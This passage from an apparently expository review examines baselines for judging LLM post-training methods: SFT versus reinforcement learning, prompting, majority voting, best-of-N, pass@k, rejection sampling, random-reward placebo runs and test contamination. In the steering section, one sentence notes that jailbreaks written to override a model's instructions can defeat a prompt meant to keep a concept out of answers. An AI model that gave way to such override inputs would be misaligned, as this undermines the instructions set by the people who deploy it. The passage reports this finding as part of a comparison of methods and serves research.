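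The reinforcement learning baseline may also have been weak. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached 43% on the kind of Sokoban puzzle used in training, compared with 92% for basic SFT. Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests. They also did not rebuild the navigation task, where Chu and colleagues had found the largest collapse.

The length of training matters as well. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at maths, but its other abilities had improved little or declined, as earlier studies had reported. After eight passes, it also beat the base model at coding, science questions and following instructions, although it had become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

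Total training doesn't fully explain the difference. With the same number of steps and batch size, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. The base model scored 44.1%, and SFT on NuminaMath, which has poorer solutions, lowered that to 38.4%. A new method that scored 50% would therefore beat two of these SFT baselines and lose to the other. Ren and colleagues' main experiments used only SFT, so they don't show whether SFT would have matched reinforcement learning.

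Even a comparison on the same prompts can give the two methods very different amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning in their setup sampled eight answers to each problem, while SFT saw one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve tasks outside maths, where reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one answer per problem scored lower. Giving SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Matching the total number of samples, about 138,000 including the wrong ones, closed the rest and also equalised the compute used for training updates. The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its answers came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the caveat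 about Lin and colleagues applies here too.

Some of the gap outside maths may not reflect a difference in reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the model trained with reinforcement learning 45.7%, and a model trained with SFT on another model's answers 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find many of the SFT model's answers. This test accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

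These studies refute the general claim that SFT only memorizes, but not the narrower claim that reinforcement learning often generalizes well without carefully designed data, whereas SFT has needed varied prompts, many answers per problem, or examples from a model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has the advantage in the vision-language models it studies, but it too tries to close the gap by changing the SFT data, in this case by filtering it. A paper that reports a win over "the SFT baseline" therefore needs to state which answers the SFT run used, how many, how varied the prompts were, and how long training lasted. Even a sensible recipe can produce a weak baseline if the training code has a bug.

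### The developer's instruct model

Researchers who start from a public base model can often also compare their model with the instruct model that the developer made from the same weights. Hochlehnert and colleagues included this comparison in their re-evaluation. The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the three models that other groups trained from it and with Qwen's instruct model.

| Test | Base model | Three RL-trained models | Instruct model |
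|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.3% | 76.5–79.4% | 82.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 56.2% | 62.2–66.2% | 67.0% |
| Minerva Math | 17.3% | 30.1–34.9% | 35.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.0% | 39.3–43.8% | 41.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.7% | 22.7–30.7% | 15.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.7% | 7.8–10.7% | 10.7% |

The first two columns show that all three methods work well on MATH-500, but they don't show that the instruct model, which was already available to download, scores higher than the trained models. The comparison is less clear on other tests. On AIME 2024, all three trained models beat the instruct model, which scored below even the base model, though that test is very small.

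Hochlehnert and colleagues name one consistent exception, Open Reasoner Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 83.9% on MATH-500, against 77.1% for the corresponding instruct model. They say it leads on all benchmarks, but in their results it trails the instruct model on Minerva Math, 31.6% to 34.9%.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also uses official instruct models as a reference, but to evaluate AI agents that do the post-training. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to post-train a base model for a target benchmark. Scores are weighted averages across four base models and seven benchmarks. The base models scored 7.5 zero-shot and 18.1 with a few examples in the prompt, and the instruct models scored 51.1. Of 22 agent set-ups, 19 beat the zero-shot score and five beat the few-shot score. The best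 scored 23.2, far below the instruct models.

Later agents have done much better, but how large their gains look still depends on what they are compared with. TrainExplorer scored 39.0, which is 31.5 points above the zero-shot base models, 20.9 above the few-shot score that Rank and colleagues reported, and 7.3 above Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same language model. Its score is also 12.1 points below that of the instruct models.

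An instruct model is a poor control for comparing training methods. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours and aims at broad ability, including chat, coding, several languages and safety. An agent with ten hours has far less compute but can concentrate on a single test. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a function-calling benchmark where Google's instruct version scored 67%. This doesn't mean that the agent had a better training method than Google. Losing to the instruct model may likewise reflect a smaller budget. The comparison helps someone decide which model to use, but a claim that one algorithm is better than another needs runs with matched data and compute.

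### When the simple comparison is enough

Some claims can be tested without comparing against a rival method. Wang and colleagues asked whether training on a single problem could raise a model's maths score at all. The right baseline for that question is the starting checkpoint, provided its score is correct. Chu and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning could work on their model without SFT first. Every run failed to improve, because without SFT the model produced long, unstructured responses from which the scoring program could not extract a reward.

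A study of one training stage can also omit the strongest competitor. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO to act as a counsellor. When the rejected answers in the training pairs were confrontational, the trained model beat the original on attunement to the client in 61% of comparisons but on persistence towards the goal in only 40%. When the rejected answers gave in to the client, both figures stayed close to 50%. SFT on the preferred answers alone gave 52% for attunement and 35% for persistence, so it did not reproduce the trade-off. The authors say they chose their baselines to isolate the contribution of preference optimization, not to represent the best possible counsellors. Their claim is about the effect of choosing different rejected answers, which they test directly by comparing runs that differ only in those answers.

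When reinforcement learning starts directly from a base model, there is no earlier SFT model, so the base model is the natural reference. The gains over Qwen2.5-Math-7B are good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a base model. Claiming that reinforcement learning is preferable to SFT also requires an SFT run on the same problems.

Limited compute is a reasonable excuse for leaving out some baselines. A small group may be unable to train and tune several established methods on a large model, and it shouldn't have to match a developer's instruct model to publish a useful idea. It can make the full comparison on a smaller model, or claim only that its training helped. Compute is a weaker excuse for omitting continued SFT, since a reinforcement learning run already generates and checks the answers needed for that control, and the group only has to save them. Comparing against the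 instruct model requires no training, only another run of the evaluation.

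## Which simple alternatives should a new method beat?

Some strong competitors need even less work than continued SFT. A researcher can write a better prompt for the starting checkpoint, or sample several answers to each question and choose among them. Neither changes the model's weights, so if either matches the new method, the claim that training was necessary is wrong. The table lists the alternatives roughly in order of setup effort, from least to most.

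| Alternative | What it costs | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A longer input for every question | The behaviour requires training |
| Majority voting | N answers to every question | Training does more than make the model's commonest answer more likely |
| Best-of-N | N answers to every question, plus a score for each | Training gets more out of the scorer than simple selection does |
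| pass@k (a measurement only) | Many answers to every test question | The model can solve problems it couldn't solve before |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Sampling, checking and a simple training run | The reinforcement learning algorithm is necessary |

### Prompting

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) examined how much of an assistant's behaviour a prompt could reproduce. It compared base models with their post-trained versions one token at a time and found that the post-trained model's preferred token fell outside the base model's top three at only 5–7% of positions. Many of the tokens at those positions, such as "However" or "Here", set the style of an answer, which a prompt might supply just as well. The paper's method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prefix before each new question, containing general instructions and three example questions with carefully written answers.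 Each answer has a friendly opening, a list of points and a short summary.

OpenAI's models graded responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a plain template, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Meta's chat version, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 4.47. Post-training therefore appears to add 1.57 points over the plain template but only 0.14 over URIAL. For Mistral-7B, the base model with URIAL scored 4.63, higher than the developer's SFT model at 4.44.

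The result did not hold up well on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded from 1 to 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models under URIAL with their official instruct versions. The instruct version had the higher average score in all nine pairs. The gap was small for Llama-2-70B (7.11 against 7.20) but large for the newer Llama-3-8B (5.75 against 7.86). Much of the gap came from the second turn, which URIAL's single-turn examples do not demonstrate. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.13 to 6.87, still well below the instruct model's 8.00.

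Zhao and colleagues also found that the examples contributed less to URIAL's performance than previously thought. URIAL's code always picks the most likely token and penalizes repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full URIAL prompt. Anyone who claims that a prompt works therefore also needs a control with the same model, the same generation settings and no prompt.

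URIAL is a weak substitute for a modern instruct model but a useful baseline for a new method that starts from a base model. When the method starts from an instruct model, a prompt is a much stronger baseline, because the model has already learned to follow instructions. The clearest evidence for this comes from research on steering.

### AxBench and the replies to it

Steering methods change a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it generates text. A common version adds a fixed vector that represents a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with simpler ones on the instruct versions of Google's Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. The comparison used 500 concepts for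 each of four combinations of model and layer.

A language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, addressed the instruction and read fluently, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer marked 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three scores zero. So a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

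The prompting baseline, which used one prompt per concept, written by a language model and placed before the instruction, averaged 0.894. The best fine-tuning method, LoReFT, which trains small adjustments to the activations, averaged 0.741, and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights, averaged 0.615. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which the benchmark's developers designed, reached 0.543. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many labelled features that a researcher can turn up or down, reached 0.165.

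Prompting also won with less tuning. For each concept, the steering methods used half of the instructions to pick the best of 14 strengths, while the prompt had no strength to tune. Prompting's lead was small on the 2-billion-parameter model, where LoReFT scored about the same, and much larger on the 9-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a separate implementation of the same kind of prompt scored 1.079 on the larger model, close to the 1.075 that AxBench reported for one of that model's layers. The baseline's high score is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular set of prompts.

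Several groups have since tried to close the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench treated sparse autoencoders unfairly because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled the features by matching them with tags from Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate strength for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to the LoRA result on several topics. They still trailed prompting, whose score also rose with the clearer labels.

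Jørgensen and Hansen add that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow prompts. That is a reasonable defence for research into how a model represents a concept, where steering provides evidence that a prompt can't. It doesn't work for a paper that recommends steering as a way to control a model, because the user of an instruct model already benefits from the developer's training and has no reason to give it up to make the comparison fairer.

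Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting by training the steering vectors on preference data. They also found that prompting was worse when the goal was to keep a concept out of the answers, because users could defeat the prompt with jailbreaks (inputs written to override a model's instructions), whereas the steered model resisted them. A baseline with higher average quality can therefore still be the worse choice for the property a user cares about.

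Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, introduced A-PSR, a method that outperformed prompting on AxBench. They measured how a successful prompt changes the model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. A-PSR learns to reproduce those changes without the prompt.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
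| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

(The layer matters only to methods that intervene at a single point in the model.)

A-PSR's lead over prompting did not hold reliably on IFEval, which tests instructions about format, such as writing in capital letters. The best version of A-PSR beat the prompt on only one of four models and trailed it by 14 points on Gemma-2-9B. This is partly because five of the instruction types take an argument, such as the number of sections to write, which a single learned behaviour can't represent. Without those types, A-PSR beat the prompt on three of the four models. Combining the two often worked best. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 66.8% with the prompt, 68.7% with A-PSR and 86.4% with both, although the combination made answers slightly less coherent.

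*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a broader evaluation from October 2026, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured what else each method changed, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The prompt was ahead again in one respect, since no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly without also doing more damage overall. On the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, but it lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the prompt.

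The overall damage score is an equally weighted average of eleven measures, and a user who cared about only one of them might rank the methods differently. The models tested are also small and date from 2024. Still, nearly two years of attempts have not overturned the main finding. A prompt that takes almost no effort to write beat most of the published alternatives, and the method that beat it on the original score was trained using prompts.

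### Majority voting

For questions with a short, checkable answer, the simplest way to use more computation is to sample N answers and return the most common one, which requires no scorer or answer key.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer almost always wins the vote. If one of the wrong answers instead came up 45% of the time, voting over many samples would reduce the chance of a right answer from 40% to almost zero. Voting therefore helps on problems where the right answer is already the model's most common answer, and hurts when a particular wrong answer is more common.

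Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, so a model that was right in 40% of its attempts at a problem may become right in nearly all of them. Comparing the trained model with a single answer from the starting checkpoint doesn't show whether it has become more consistent in this way or learned to solve harder problems. If the trained model's single answer is only as accurate as the starting checkpoint's majority vote, training has reduced the number of answers the model needs to generate, but there is little sign that it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

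An evaluation should also apply majority voting to the trained model, because its users can sample several answers too. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under majority voting, so it added to what voting achieved alone. It did not improve the chance that at least one of the sampled answers was right. The paper interpreted these results to mean that training had made good answers more reliable without adding to the model's fundamental abilities.

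### Best-of-N

When answers don't have a short final result to vote on, a reward model can pick the best of the N samples instead. Reinforcement learning would usually use the same model for its reward, so the comparison tests whether training makes better use of it than simple selection does.

Best-of-N sampling from the starting checkpoint, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, is a strong baseline. An answer's percentile $v$ is the share of the checkpoint's possible answers to the same prompt that score below it. For a single sample, $v$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, $v$ has density $N v^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1, and mean $N/(N+1)$. On average, best-of-16 therefore returns an answer at about the 94th percentile, and best-of-128 one at about the 99th.

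The same density shows how far selection moves the output distribution away from the starting checkpoint's:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \log\left(N v^{N-1}\right) dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The logarithm splits into $\log N$ and $(N-1)\log v$. The average of $\log v$ under this density is $-1/N$, which gives the right-hand side. For N = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). For N = 128, it is 4.85 − 0.99, or about 3.86 nats. Multiplying the number of samples by eight therefore adds only about 2 nats.

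Researchers have often treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), by Beirami and colleagues, proves that it is an upper bound. The formula is close to exact when the model has so many possible answers that none has much probability on its own, and no two get the same score. Otherwise it can be far too high. Suppose the scorer is a program that marks half of the model's answers as correct, and the system picks at random among those that pass. Best-of-16 then returns a correct answer almost every time, which doubles the probability of each correct answer. The true divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, well below the formula's 1.84. A paper that plots quality against KL and uses the formula for best-of-N may therefore make this baseline look less efficient than it is.

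Best-of-N is also affected by the scorer's mistakes. If a reward model overrates long answers, searching through 128 samples is more likely to turn up a long, bad one than searching through four. The trained model can have the same problem because it learned from the scorer. A higher reward therefore isn't enough to show that either method's answers are better, and the final comparison needs a different judge.

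The drawback is that best-of-128 generates 128 answers to return one, whereas a trained model generates only one. Chaudhry's GRPO run sampled 19,200 answers, and best-of-16 would generate as many on 1,200 questions. Training updates also take compute, so the real break-even point is somewhat higher. Selection may be the better choice for a few hundred difficult questions, but for a public service with millions of users, a trained model that only equals best-of-16 is a real achievement. A paper can claim that achievement if it presents the result as a saving in compute rather than as higher quality.

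### pass@k and what training adds

If the scorer has the answer key, best-of-N always picks a correct answer if the samples include one. Such a system has no use in deployment, because anyone with the answer key doesn't need the model. But its success rate, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and so gives some idea of which problems the model can solve.

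Sampling exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. Evaluators usually sample a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 56 of those miss both correct answers. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. The more obvious calculation treats the success rate as exactly 20% and computes $1 - 0.8^5$, which gives 67.2%. This method underestimates pass@5 on average.

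In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR, for values of k up to the hundreds. The trained models did far better at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k grew and eventually overtook them. The paper concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also removes some routes that occasionally lead to a solution.

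An invented example shows how both can happen. A base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. Training produces a model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 1, the trained model leads by 80% to 2%. At k = 256, it still solves 80%, while the base model would be expected to solve $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99.4%.

Researchers disagree about whether this means that the base model can "already" solve the problems. With enough attempts, a model can hit the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score about 64% at k = 1,024, and on a multiple-choice test with four options it would score 90% at k = 8. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and also tested coding, where a random guess has practically no chance of passing the tests. They saw a similar pattern there.

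Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They gave credit for a correct final answer only if the reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. Under this rule, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, even at large k. The advantage was less clear on easier tests that the base model could mostly solve. This is good evidence that lucky answers explain part of the crossover, although it depends on a judge model that can make mistakes on long derivations.

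*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether the runs in such studies were long enough. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. At high k, the trained model beat its starting checkpoint on some tasks, including some that the checkpoint failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the checkpoint was weakest, and smallest on mathematics it could already do. The checkpoint had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the result doesn't directly apply to training from a base model.

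Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent sign of a loss of variety for k up to 10. This is reassuring for someone who plans to sample a few answers, but it doesn't rule out a crossover at k = 256.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Short RLVR runs on familiar mathematics work in large part by making existing solutions more likely, and the loss of variety shows up mainly at large k. It is still unclear how far longer training on less familiar tasks goes beyond that, and pass@k may not settle the question. A trained model can learn something new and still score below its base model at k = 256 because its answers have become more alike.

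It is also unclear how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and a base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. Raising that to once in two attempts gives the model a new ability for any practical purpose, even if it only "sharpens" what the model could already do in principle. A claim that a method expands a model's abilities should therefore come with the whole curve over k and a check of the reasoning, though neither is needed to claim that the model answers more questions correctly on the first try.

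### Training on the model's own correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the comparison method in Chaudhry's experiment, is the simplest way to train a model on selected outputs. It uses the same prompts and checker as RLVR, so comparing the two is a good test of whether a more elaborate algorithm adds anything.

The two methods differ in how they weight the answers. Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct. Rejection sampling gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and ignores the others. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight were correct, the weights would be +0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore trains on wrong answers as well as correct ones, and gives larger weights to whichever are rarer. Rejection sampling also keeps training on problems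 that the model always solves, whereas GRPO gives those answers a weight of zero.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RAFT, a version of rejection sampling that draws new answers from the current model throughout training, performed competitively with GRPO and PPO on mathematics. RAFT tended to improve quickly at first and then fall behind as its answers became less varied, which suggests that training on wrong answers helps mainly by keeping the model exploring. In their ablations, most of GRPO's advantage over simpler reinforcement learning came from skipping problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, while rescaling the rewards within each group mattered much less. Rejection sampling also skips these problems, because it trains only on correct answers.

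In contrast, Chaudhry found a 9.2-point lead for GRPO. The two comparisons used different tasks, models and baselines. Chaudhry's baseline trained repeatedly on a stored set of answers, whereas RAFT keeps replacing its answers as the model improves. Part of GRPO's lead may therefore come from fresh samples, which don't require GRPO. A paper that claims an advantage for its reinforcement learning algorithm should compare it with the baseline that resamples. The stored version takes less compute and is enough to support the more modest claim that reinforcement learning beats a single round of SFT.

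Methods that choose or reweight training data also have simple competitors. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, consider a developer who has a few examples of the task they care about and a large pool of loosely related ones. Their method computes the update that the few examples call for, $\hat g_\star$, and then takes the closest update $u$ that the larger pool supports:

$$u = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - \hat g_\star \rVert^2$$

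If the set $U$ allows every possible update, the solution is $\hat g_\star$ itself, and the method reduces to ordinary training on the few examples. This takes little compute but is likely to overfit. Ordinary training on the whole pool is more stable but may pull the model towards the wrong task. A more complex method for combining the data has to beat both. Hu and colleagues report that their method's gains are largest when the pool and the task are badly matched, and that standard training remains competitive when they are well matched.

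## Would the gain appear with a meaningless signal, or on another model?

Prompting, voting and rejection sampling baselines replace a new method with something simpler. A placebo run keeps the method's training procedure and changes only the reward, basing it on random noise, wrong labels or a trivial property of the answer. If the model improves almost as much with the placebo reward, most of the gain doesn't depend on the information in the real reward.

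### Training on noise and wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a set of maths problems, using five different rewards. Each reward gave an answer one point if it met a condition and zero otherwise:

- true reward: the answer is correct;
- majority vote: the answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training;
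- wrong labels: the answer matches that most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong;
- format: the response contains a box with something in it;
- random: a coin flip comes up heads.

The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows its gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| True reward | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | 27.1 points |
| Wrong labels | 24.1 points |
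| Random | 21.4 points |
| Format | 13.8 points |

(The figures for true and random rewards also appear in the current version of the paper, from February 2026. The others come from the first version.)

The random reward therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The exact share is uncertain, partly because the starting score was probably too low, as Chandak and colleagues argued. It also depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the format reward had added 22.0 points and the random reward 15.6, but after 300 steps the random reward had added more. The wrong-label run is an imperfect control because it used different problems as well as a different reward.

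Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which produced gains less reliably. On Llama and OLMo models, the placebo rewards usually did nothing or made the model worse.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with true rewards, but fell to 26.8% with random rewards and 26.4% with wrong labels.

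The difference between model families also affects published methods. Shao and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' method, which trains on a single problem, and test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on unlabelled test questions and treats the model's most common answer as correct. Both worked about as well as true rewards on Qwen models but often failed on the other models. If a paper tests a new reward only on Qwen, readers can't tell whether the reward is informative or whether almost any reward would have worked.

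### A habit that training made more common

Writing code more often could explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain. The original model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to generate the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. After training on any of the placebo rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

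This could be a coincidence if the model mostly used code on easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore made it begin every answer with a sentence in which it said it would use Python. This raised its score by 15.0 points, from 49.4% to 64.4%, without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate without it. Nearly all of its gain from training came from problems on which it stopped using code. Training seems to have moved each model towards whichever approach already worked better for it.

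Code doesn't explain all of the gain. When the reward also required an answer to contain no Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but wrong labels helped as much as before on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so training on them still rewards mostly sound reasoning. Training may also have reduced other unhelpful behaviors, such as repetition.

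With true rewards, unlike with the placebos, the model used code more often at first, then less often as its plain-language answers improved. Two rewards can therefore produce similar benchmark gains while teaching the model different things.

### A bias in the training algorithm

If using more code helps, a reward that favours code will raise the score. A reward assigned by coin flip doesn't favour any kind of answer, so its upward and downward pushes on each answer should cancel when averaged over many flips. Even if most of the answers it rewards are correct, most of those it penalizes would be correct too, because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group.

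They may fail to cancel because of clipping, a rule that limits how far a token's probability can move while GRPO takes several training steps on the same batch of answers. Let $\rho$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and let the limit be 20%. GRPO drops upward pushes once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2 and downward pushes once $\rho$ falls below 0.8, but it still applies pushes that move $\rho$ back toward 1.

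Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why clipping favours likely tokens. If a token's old probability is 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token never enters the range where only downward pushes count. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where only upward pushes count, so on balance clipping helps keep its probability high. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either one.

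Oertell, Zhan and colleagues showed the bias without a language model, using a two-armed bandit problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options with the same average reward. If the algorithm starts by choosing option A 65% of the time, training should have no systematic effect on that figure, because neither option is better. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, showed no bias, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. If option A is writing code, the same drift would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B and harm a model that is worse with code.

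They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with several algorithms. Its performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which are designed to follow the true gradient of the reward. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

Shao and colleagues also found that random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement when they removed clipping from GRPO in three different ways, although some runs still improved by chance. One run with random rewards is therefore weak evidence, whether the score goes up or down.

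It is less clear that clipping can explain a gain of 21 points. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derived limits on the size of clipping's effect and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and on QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. These gains conflict with the claim that only Qwen-Math models benefit. Some of their models had already been trained on a stronger model's outputs, so the Llama results in different papers may not be comparable.

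### Had the model seen the test?

Another explanation is contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's pre-training data. A placebo might then help the model produce answers it had memorized.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for memorization by giving models only the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. It measured how often they reproduced the rest word for word and how often they gave the right answer without seeing the full problem.

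| Model and test | Rest of problem reproduced | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems come from a May 2025 release, after Qwen2.5 came out. A model could hardly complete the older problems exactly so often without having seen them. The comparison with newer problems is necessary because some endings are easy to guess. Both models exactly completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems when given 80% of each one.

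This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gains from placebo rewards. To test that, the paper created RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that Qwen could not have memorized. The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never give the model a point. The paper instead gave partial credit for a close answer. If the model answers $a$ and the correct value is $b$, the reward is

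$$r = 1 - 0.5\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. An exact answer earns 1, and an answer that is far off in both absolute and relative terms earns 0.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on five-step and ten-step expressions. Its average reward exceeded the best of 16 answers from the starting checkpoint. Random rewards and wrong labels produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, which faded on ten-step ones. An inverted reward, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

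The paper concludes that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. Results on AIME in *Spurious Rewards* also suggest contamination. On the 2024 contest, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's training data ended, true rewards did clearly better than all the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Both contests have very few problems, though.

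But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in content as well as age. It requires long calculations with decimals, where the habits that help on competition problems may not help. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems. The model can't have done this just by repeating memorized answers, although it may have memorized the method.

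*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the effect to particular layers of the model that seem to trigger and carry out the recall of memorized answers. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the study needs to prove, because a model could also start solving a problem by switching to a better approach.

### Was the model already good at the task?

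*Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026) separates contamination from ability. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and logic problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It counted a model as already strong on a test if its pass@k was high, and it used truncated problems to test for contamination.

The most useful test is Operation, part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench. Both models did well on it, but neither could exactly reproduce the rest of any truncated problem. SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, also showed no sign of memorization, but both models did poorly on it.

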